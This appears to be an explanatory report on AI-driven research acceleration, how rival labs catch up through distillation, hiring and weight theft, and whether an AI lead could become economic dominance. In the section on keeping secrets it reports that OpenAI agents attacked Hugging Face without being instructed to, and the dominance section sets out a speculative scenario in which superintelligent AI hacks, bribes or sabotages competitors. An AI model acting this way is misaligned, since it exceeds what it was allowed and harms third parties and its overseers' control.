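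Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would fit one big step when Mythos came out and otherwise no change in pace. Only the unreleased models show a steady acceleration. Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, about when developers learned to train models to reason step by step.

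Anthropic's view is close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though both estimates are based on Anthropic's data.

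Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code too, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

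The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements and the interview doesn't. Things may have changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any help from AI. Either way, two leading companies let AI write most of their code and only one of them measured a large speed-up, so writing code is evidently not what limits the pace of research.

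### Choosing experiments

Much of AI research is deciding which experiments to run and what to make of the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from coding. They gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. Each model or expert proposed experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them all on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best expert result became the standard to beat.

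The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing time to get an equally good result. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

This is strong evidence that AI can make experiments go further, but not that research as a whole is 2.3 times as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn looked only at final scores, ignoring computing time, they found no acceleration. The scores had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have been reaching expert-level results much sooner, but they haven't been going beyond those results any faster than before.

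None of the 540 classified final solutions contained an idea that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. This may be less of a limitation than it seems, because the human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their solutions combined known methods, and 20% only tuned an existing one. A 40-hour problem may not call for new ideas, and much of the real progress in AI has come from combining and tuning old ones.

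Every problem also came with a quick, accurate score, which frontier researchers rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The strongest human experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck, because they measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

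And someone else had already chosen the problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents make that choice by giving them only the research literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents picked similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A proposal can be good without matching published work, so this test may slightly underrate the models. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models failed at designing useful new evaluations.

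### The objection that experiments need compute

In their basic calculation, Eth and Davidson assume that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. Many people doubt this, because a researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting to use them.

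Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula for this, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research per month ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Doubling labour alone then multiplies research output by only √2, or about 1.4. By the earlier derivation, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ √2 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r is greater than 2. With the central estimate of 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

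Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. A training method that needs half the compute lets a developer run twice as many tests on the same chips. If the compute needed per experiment halves each time software efficiency doubles, both inputs double together and the threshold drops back to 1. If it halves only once for every two doublings, the threshold is 1.33, still just above the central estimate. So a person who accepts r = 1.2 can expect either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how far good experiments can shrink. Small experiments often predict what will work in a large model, but not always, so a developer may have to test its most important ideas at close to full size.

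Better choice of experiments helps in the same way. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgment, describes good taste as a compute multiplier, because a researcher who picks the right experiment doesn't have to run the others. TasteVal is the best evidence so far that AI can make such choices well. In an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI research becomes self-sustaining only if each extra point on Epoch's index of capabilities raises effective research effort by about 17%. Reports from developers suggested about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that, if frontier research behaved like their small problems, adding the gains from better experiments would cross the threshold under most of the model's assumptions, but only in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, AI research would sustain itself only under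 the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, compute can't be a very tight bottleneck yet. Cotra estimates how much AI must have multiplied research labour to produce that doubling. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. By the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settles on about ten times, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day.

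Others give very different estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses five times, and the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic had said about 40, roughly ten times the fourfold speed-up it was then observing. With estimates running from 5 to 40, nobody can say with any confidence how much limited compute holds research back. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR has warned that people are bad at judging this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

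Training time is another limit, because a new generation of models can take months to train, however clever the researchers are. More efficient methods shorten training runs, as Eth and Davidson note, but a developer may prefer to use the efficiency gains to train a bigger model. Capability could hardly double every two weeks if each doubling needed a new model trained from scratch. At that pace, most of the gains would have to come from quicker changes, such as further training of an existing model or better tools around it. A compulsory wait before developers use new models in their research, which Amodei has proposed, would slow the loop further.

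### Rivals in the same loop

Even a strong feedback loop widens the lead, measured in months, only if it speeds up the leader more than its rivals. METR's figures are slight evidence that this is happening. The acceleration was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. If the difference is real and Anthropic's rivals are moving at the lower rate, then in a year Anthropic would make nearly 23 months of progress at the old pace and its rivals nearly 17. Its lead would grow by about four months, the time its rivals would need to make the extra six months of progress at their faster pace.

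But the difference may not be real. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also considered whether Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or whether other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The rankings don't show Anthropic pulling away by four months either, since Google briefly passed it in October. Private models could rank differently. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's report to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it knows things that its rivals don't.

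Having more chips could easily outweigh a short head start. In the growth model, a developer with twice as much compute for research does twice as much research each month, so each doubling takes half the time. Suppose it enters the loop three months after the leader, with software as good as the leader's was when the leader entered. Three months later, it has done six months' worth of the leader's work and has caught up, whatever the value of r. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because twice as many researchers working in parallel don't get twice as much done. But a follower with enough compute could still overtake the leader during an intelligence explosion, even without copying anything.

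## How rivals catch up

Followers rarely have to work everything out themselves. They read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers and sometimes steal its files. How long a lead lasts depends partly on how fast these methods work and on what the leader would give up to stop them.

### Published research and the copying of o1

A paper that describes a training method in detail lets any group with enough chips try it within weeks. Much vaguer information can also help. Suppose 20 approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A team that tries them in random order needs ten and a half months on average. If it hears that a rival has succeeded, it knows the problem can be solved and can justify spending more on the search, though it still doesn't know which approach to try. A hint that narrows the field to four cuts the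 average to two and a half months, and a paper that names the right approach cuts it to one.

The best documented case is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, but did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek had released a preview of its own reasoning model by 20 November, ten weeks later. Alibaba followed about a week after that, and Google in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The basic method had spread by the end of 2024, though an open model took four to eight and a half months to match o1-preview's scores, depending on the tests.

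Rivals had plenty of clues about how to build a system like o1. Cloutier and colleagues mention an earlier paper on rewarding a model for its reasoning process and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation per answer. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, adds that OpenAI's announcement made similar systems much easier to build by including a graph of o1's performance against the computation it used. Some rivals had probably started before September, so the ten-week gap may partly reflect their own independent work.

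A leading developer can stop publishing its research, though this makes recruitment harder because many researchers want credit for their work. But OpenAI kept how it trained o1 secret, and this delayed rivals by only a few months.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers also know things that never get into papers, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released their first public model about two years later. The company now competes with OpenAI for first place.

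California, where many of the leading developers are based, voids nearly all non-compete agreements, so a researcher can move to a rival within days. The rival needs longer to use what the researcher knows, because its code and computers are different and one person usually knows only part of a method. A leader can pay people to stay, or divide its research so that few employees see all of it, but then its own teams learn less from each other. Staff movement probably does more to keep American companies level with one another than to help Chinese ones.

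### Distillation from a public service

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. This saves a great deal of work, because the weaker model doesn't have to find by trial and error the solutions that the stronger one has already found. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

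OpenAI began complaining about this in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and reported far larger figures, with totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

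| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude for purposes other than training, passing some of their customers' requests to it and presenting the answers as their own. These accusations come from one competitor, and outsiders can't check the counts, but others have made accusations too. In September, a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese firms and described distillation as the core of their strategy. Later that month, OpenAI linked a distillation campaign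 to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

Distillation can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Bans don't slow distillation much, since new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, as Just Security reports. According to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, students, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to American models through middlemen, sometimes for 70% to 90% below the official price. The middlemen can then sell records of these conversations to AI developers. The supply is hard to cut off because much of this training data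 is a by-product of ordinary demand.

How much distillation has helped rivals catch up is disputed. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. SCSP, which is worried about distillation, concedes that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. The US agencies' advisory doesn't settle the matter. Its list of the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3 omits o1 and includes some, such as GPT-5, that came out months after R1, though the agencies may have later versions of R1 and V3 in mind. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic describes the campaigns it traced as aimed at its Opus models and mentions only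 one distillation case involving Fable.

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's commerce ministry calls the US claims groundless and says distillation is a common practice that American companies use too. The technique is common, including among American companies, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

Distillation probably shortens the lag, though nobody has measured by how much. It helps a follower stay close to the leader more than it helps the follower get ahead, because the follower has to wait for the leader to release a model and can't overtake it by imitation alone.

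Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning instead of showing it in full, and can require suspicious customers to verify their identity. It says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. One developer can therefore protect its own model without doing much to stop a rival from catching up.

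### Theft of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished model at once, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had to produce the plutonium. The thief does need chips to run the model and may not know how to build the next one, so a single theft closes the gap for only one generation.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

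| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Budget of such an attack, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND thought that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would take at least five years and help from national security agencies. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 but said they were not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts the protections at around level 3. Developers publish few details about their security, so it's hard to say more precisely what level they have reached today.

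Insiders and trusted partners can be a bigger problem than hackers. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups. A state that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the public record may leave out the most important cases.

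AI is also making attacks cheaper. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its hacking tools automatically whenever security software detected them. RAND's budgets are from 2024, and the same money probably buys a more capable attack now. Defenders have AI too, but the strongest protection still requires giving fewer people and machines access to the weights. That slows research and is hard to do while serving a model to millions of customers.

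### Independent rediscovery

Even if the leader leaked nothing, rivals could find the same ideas, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. More compute makes rediscovery faster. If the team with 20 approaches had enough chips to test five at once, it would find the right one in two and a half months on average, the same time as the team with the good hint.

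Rediscovering the leader's methods independently is extremely expensive for a newcomer. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that an independent frontier project run by a coalition of middle powers might cost around $500 billion over four years, which he called an educated guess. He distinguishes a developer that does everything itself, four months late, from one that stays four months behind by watching and distilling the leader's models. Both would get the same benchmark scores, but only the independent developer could keep up if the leader stopped releasing models.

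### Keeping models off the market

A leader could stop distillation by not selling its best model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

A developer that withheld its newest model would lose revenue. Anthropic's sales in August were running at about $5.4 billion a month, and developers need that kind of money to pay for chips. A company could lose less by continuing to sell an older model, but its customers would leave if a competitor offered something better. Selling the newest model also has a drawback. Leicht points out that if a follower is always four months behind, the leader has only four months to profit from each model before a free one undercuts it. A developer that expected a decisive advantage within months might accept the lost sales, but one that needed to raise money probably couldn't.

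Governments can also force a model off the market. In June 2026, US export controls covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls.

### Limits on chip exports

Chip controls slow every route that needs a lot of computing, including rediscovery. American policy on these controls has been erratic. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It later approved exports of the more powerful H200, but a US official said in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin,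 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries. According to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings, the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Most of the rule's effect on Chinese models is therefore still to come.

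Smuggling may matter as much as renting. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million. Huawei's 910C sales up to the end of March were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. If these figures are approximately right, China's domestic supply is still too small to replace what its companies get from Nvidia, and strict enforcement would hurt them.

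The controls are costly for the United States too. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who expect a faster shift to Chinese chips. It also cites a CNBC report that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen through 2027. Diplomatic concerns limit the controls as well. In mid-June, according to Uren, the administration shelved a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

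Chip controls could help a national lead last, but they do nothing for one American developer against another.

### Whether secrets would keep once AI does the research

All these channels work while people do most of the research. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks leaks would largely stop once AI took over the research. Thousands of employees can gossip, change jobs or spy, but hardly any humans would know the important secrets of a laboratory staffed by AI, and he thinks it would be easy to stop the AIs from leaking. A leader with much better AI would also be harder to hack. Rivals could still buy its products and take them apart, but human engineers would work so slowly that the products would be obsolete by the time they had copied them.

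Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but he thinks more of today's diffusion comes from selling and publishing. A country with very capable AI would have abundant cognitive work to sell, and most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are abroad, so its AI companies would compete to sell their services there. An American system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in a German factory, and the know-how would then be in Germany. A government could ban such sales, but it would give up a lot of income and might lose the business to China.

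They also disagree about how fast copying would be. Suppose a product takes c months to copy at today's speed. If AI makes the leader's research s times as fast and the follower's copying f times as fast, then while the follower is copying, the leader makes

c × s/f

months of progress at today's pace. Take a product that would now take six months to copy, and a leader working at 100 times today's speed. If the follower has only human engineers, the leader gains 50 years of progress before the copy is ready. If the follower's AI makes copying ten times as fast, the leader gains five years, and if both sides have equally fast AI, it gains just six months.

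Whether a follower can catch up depends mainly on how good its AI is. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that has superintelligence months before anyone else, while Davidson started by assuming that followers have strong AI too. When they discussed it, Davidson accepted that a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion could leave followers too weak to copy the leader in time. But he thinks they might catch up later, if AI progress levelled off while the new industries still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the industrial growth to come too quickly for that.

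The history of o1 supports Davidson's view that rivals can learn a lot from announcements and products without spying. But nobody seems to have distilled the Mythos models, so a leader willing to forgo sales can block at least one way of catching up. Better evidence would come from comparing how long rivals take to match models that were never on general sale and models that were. If the unsold models stay ahead for much longer, then selling models helps rivals substantially, and a leader could prevent this by not selling. The restrictions on chips and distillation are a rougher test. If Chinese developers are still about three months behind at the end of 2027, they must have been relying less on American chips and models than US officials think. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because the US is tightening both restrictions at once.

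The ratio s/f could be measured more directly. Researchers could give a six-month-old model access to a newer system's products and announcements, then compare how long the older model takes to reproduce the advance with how long the newer system took to make it. Kokotajlo's argument also requires AI researchers that reliably keep secrets, which developers could test before relying on them. Getting that reliability may not be easy, since OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to.

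## Whether a lead in AI could become economic dominance

A country that stayed ahead in AI despite its rivals' copying could try to gain a decisive advantage without threatening anyone, by growing until its economy was far larger than all others combined. Tom Davidson examined this for Forethought in August 2025, leaving aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent it. He calls the work speculative and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

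### Why a larger economy might grow faster

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow at the same rate, the ratio will still be eight to one a century from now.

Davidson thinks this could change once machines can do physical work as well as cognitive work, which is a higher bar than AGI in the purely cognitive sense. Today a country can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers. With AI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce more income to spend on still more of them. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

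Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and k is 0.01, they grow at 2% and 1% a year at first.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
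|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation must stop being true before then. The follower stays exactly 50 years behind on the same path. The ratio of their outputs grows only because the growth rate rises along that path, just as a fixed lead of a few months in AI research becomes a wider gap in capability when research speeds up.

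One country could end up with nearly all of world output this way only if growth became fast enough to double output every couple of years. Davidson finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow output to double in weeks.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. If countries trade, they grow together as a bloc, and larger blocs grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time and the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

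The US and its allies are already above that line, and the US alone might cross it if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. That is roughly its share if the ratio of American output to everyone else's goes from 1:3 to 8:3. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the others. But the administration wants to achieve dominance partly through technology exports, which Davidson thinks are a major reason a leader might not stay ahead.

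Even a country with most of the world's output can't make everything itself. If the US cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, but the US keeps its majority and then outgrows the rest. If US output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The US could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserve its lead. Davidson therefore doesn't think dependence on foreign suppliers would stop a determined leader.

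Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the US for decades in the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technology. If the US government banned foreign sales of AI to slow copying, it would lose income, and cutting off other democracies would also conflict with values many Americans hold. Davidson can imagine two kinds of leader that might ban sales anyway. One is a small group that has seized power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The other is a bloc of the US and its allies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries and extends its existing chip controls.

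The members of a dominant bloc might also worry that a smaller bloc among them will later outgrow the rest. If 100 people each control 1% of the world economy, and 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

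He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep a US-led bloc below 90% of world output. This is a much weaker claim than the growth equation suggests, because the leading country's government has to want dominance enough to give up a lot of trade.

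### Resources in space

A leader could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

Claiming resources in space wouldn't obviously favour the leader. If a country with 60% of world output claimed 60% of the solar system, its share would stay at 60%. Its share would rise only if arriving first let it claim more than that, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

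Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Technology can't improve forever, so other countries would eventually catch up and its share of output would fall. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system in the meantime, it would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. This argument applies only to a country that already dominates Earth's economy, and other countries would have strong reasons to object before it launched the first solar collectors.

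### One company against the world

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. The company would then have nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but hardly any factories, mines or robots.

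The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would have to build machines that build more machines, and it would have to overtake the rest of the world before a rival caught up in AI. Davidson generously gives it $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

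which is enough. But he expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

In a discussion of Forethought's article, Davidson decided that this calculation had been too pessimistic. The company needs fast-doubling robots by the time its software stops improving rapidly, not as soon as it reaches AGI, because rivals can't get AI about as good until then. By that point it would have had much better AI and more time to experiment with robots. The most plausible case he can see, which he still bets against, starts with a lead of around six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double monthly and then faster. The robots would have to double every 17 days on average to pass $400 trillion in those six months.

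Daniel Kokotajlo is more confident that a company could turn a lead in AI into economic dominance. He imagines the company selling drugs, software and films designed by superintelligence, and spending the income on materials and labour for its own robot economy. It would keep its best technology and sell only the second best. Once it had outgrown everyone else, the money it had paid them would be almost worthless.

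Davidson replies that the company would need the help of existing businesses, which could charge a lot for it. ASML, for example, could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it, bribing its staff or going directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because such companies already keep secrets on machines with no internet connection and in people's heads. Going to the suppliers would take many months, since ASML's factories contain years of their output. He thinks Kokotajlo's strongest argument is that a leader might sabotage its rivals' AI for years, leaving ASML with nobody else to work with.

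The disagreement depends mostly on how soon robots could build more robots. Kokotajlo gives at least a 5% chance that superintelligent AI could build nanobots, microscopic machines that would make current factories irrelevant, in under three months. He admits that this sounds like science fiction, but says nuclear weapons and mobile phones would once have sounded that way too. He also suggested that with a six-month lead, even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he withdrew a version of the example in which the US had over ten times as much compute as Israel, because the US would catch up too quickly. A company with a six-month lead might have the same problem, since its rivals might also have more chips.

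### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation has one feedback loop and does not let followers copy the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a fuller model for RAND in which the leader's gains widen its lead while a follower's imitation narrows it. A decisive economic advantage in this model means only that a lead in resources keeps reinforcing itself. The leader may not want to dominate anyone, and its wealth may not enable it to.

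The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity it has to run AI. All three are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. They change according to three equations:

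yearly change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The technology gap widens when the leader learns from using its AI, but it can learn only from AI it has the hardware to run. The deployment gap widens when better technology makes AI worth using in more places, though a shortage of hardware limits this. The hardware gap widens when the leader spends its extra income, Δy, on chips and data centres. If investors respond quickly and hardware is plentiful, Δy equals Δx + Δz. φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's initial head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months.

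| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Stable gap" example |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How a technology gap changes by itself: it shrinks if negative, grows if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
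| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |

Sytsma based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of people, and the range for λh on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. The range for μ runs from about today's spending on AI infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of world output, to 10%, the scale of a wartime effort. Nobody has comparable evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma tried values from no effect to a very strong one.

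### Widening without an intelligence explosion

If λx is positive, better AI directly helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, so the gap grows. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. But Sytsma shows that a lead can also grow when λx is negative and technology spreads to the follower.

One way is a flywheel between technology and deployment. Better AI leads to more use, and more use leads to better AI. Left alone, a technology gap of Δx pulls the deployment gap towards ρ/|λz| times its own size. Learning from that deployment then adds β times as much to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx| times Δx. The gap widens if learning adds more than copying removes, which means

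βρ > λxλz

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI just because its AI is better. It has to earn more, buy chips with the income and learn from running them. The gap then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma's "stable gap" example shows how much difference hardware can make. With the values in the table, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the flywheel is easily strong enough to widen the gap if hardware is plentiful. The leader's advantage would then double on the logarithmic scale about every five years. But the deployment gap would outgrow the hardware gap, so the leader would run short of chips. The condition for scarce hardware would then apply, and the example fails it because βμ (0.010) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015). The gap therefore closes, but the equations imply that it takes about 32 years to halve on the logarithmic scale, for example from a fourfold lead to a twofold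 one.

If μ rose from 0.05 to about 0.065, meaning that the leader put somewhat more of its extra income into hardware, the gap would widen instead, even with scarce chips. Nobody knows these values nearly that precisely, so we can't use the model to predict whether the gap would widen in the real economy.

### What goes into the simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn values, four lengths of head start, and investment that responded either quickly or slowly. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the lead eventually disappeared in 20% to 24% of runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62%. In the rest, the gap was growing but had not reached that size, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

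To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. A gap that large would be an enormous advantage, though not necessarily a decisive one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and the US still can't dominate it.

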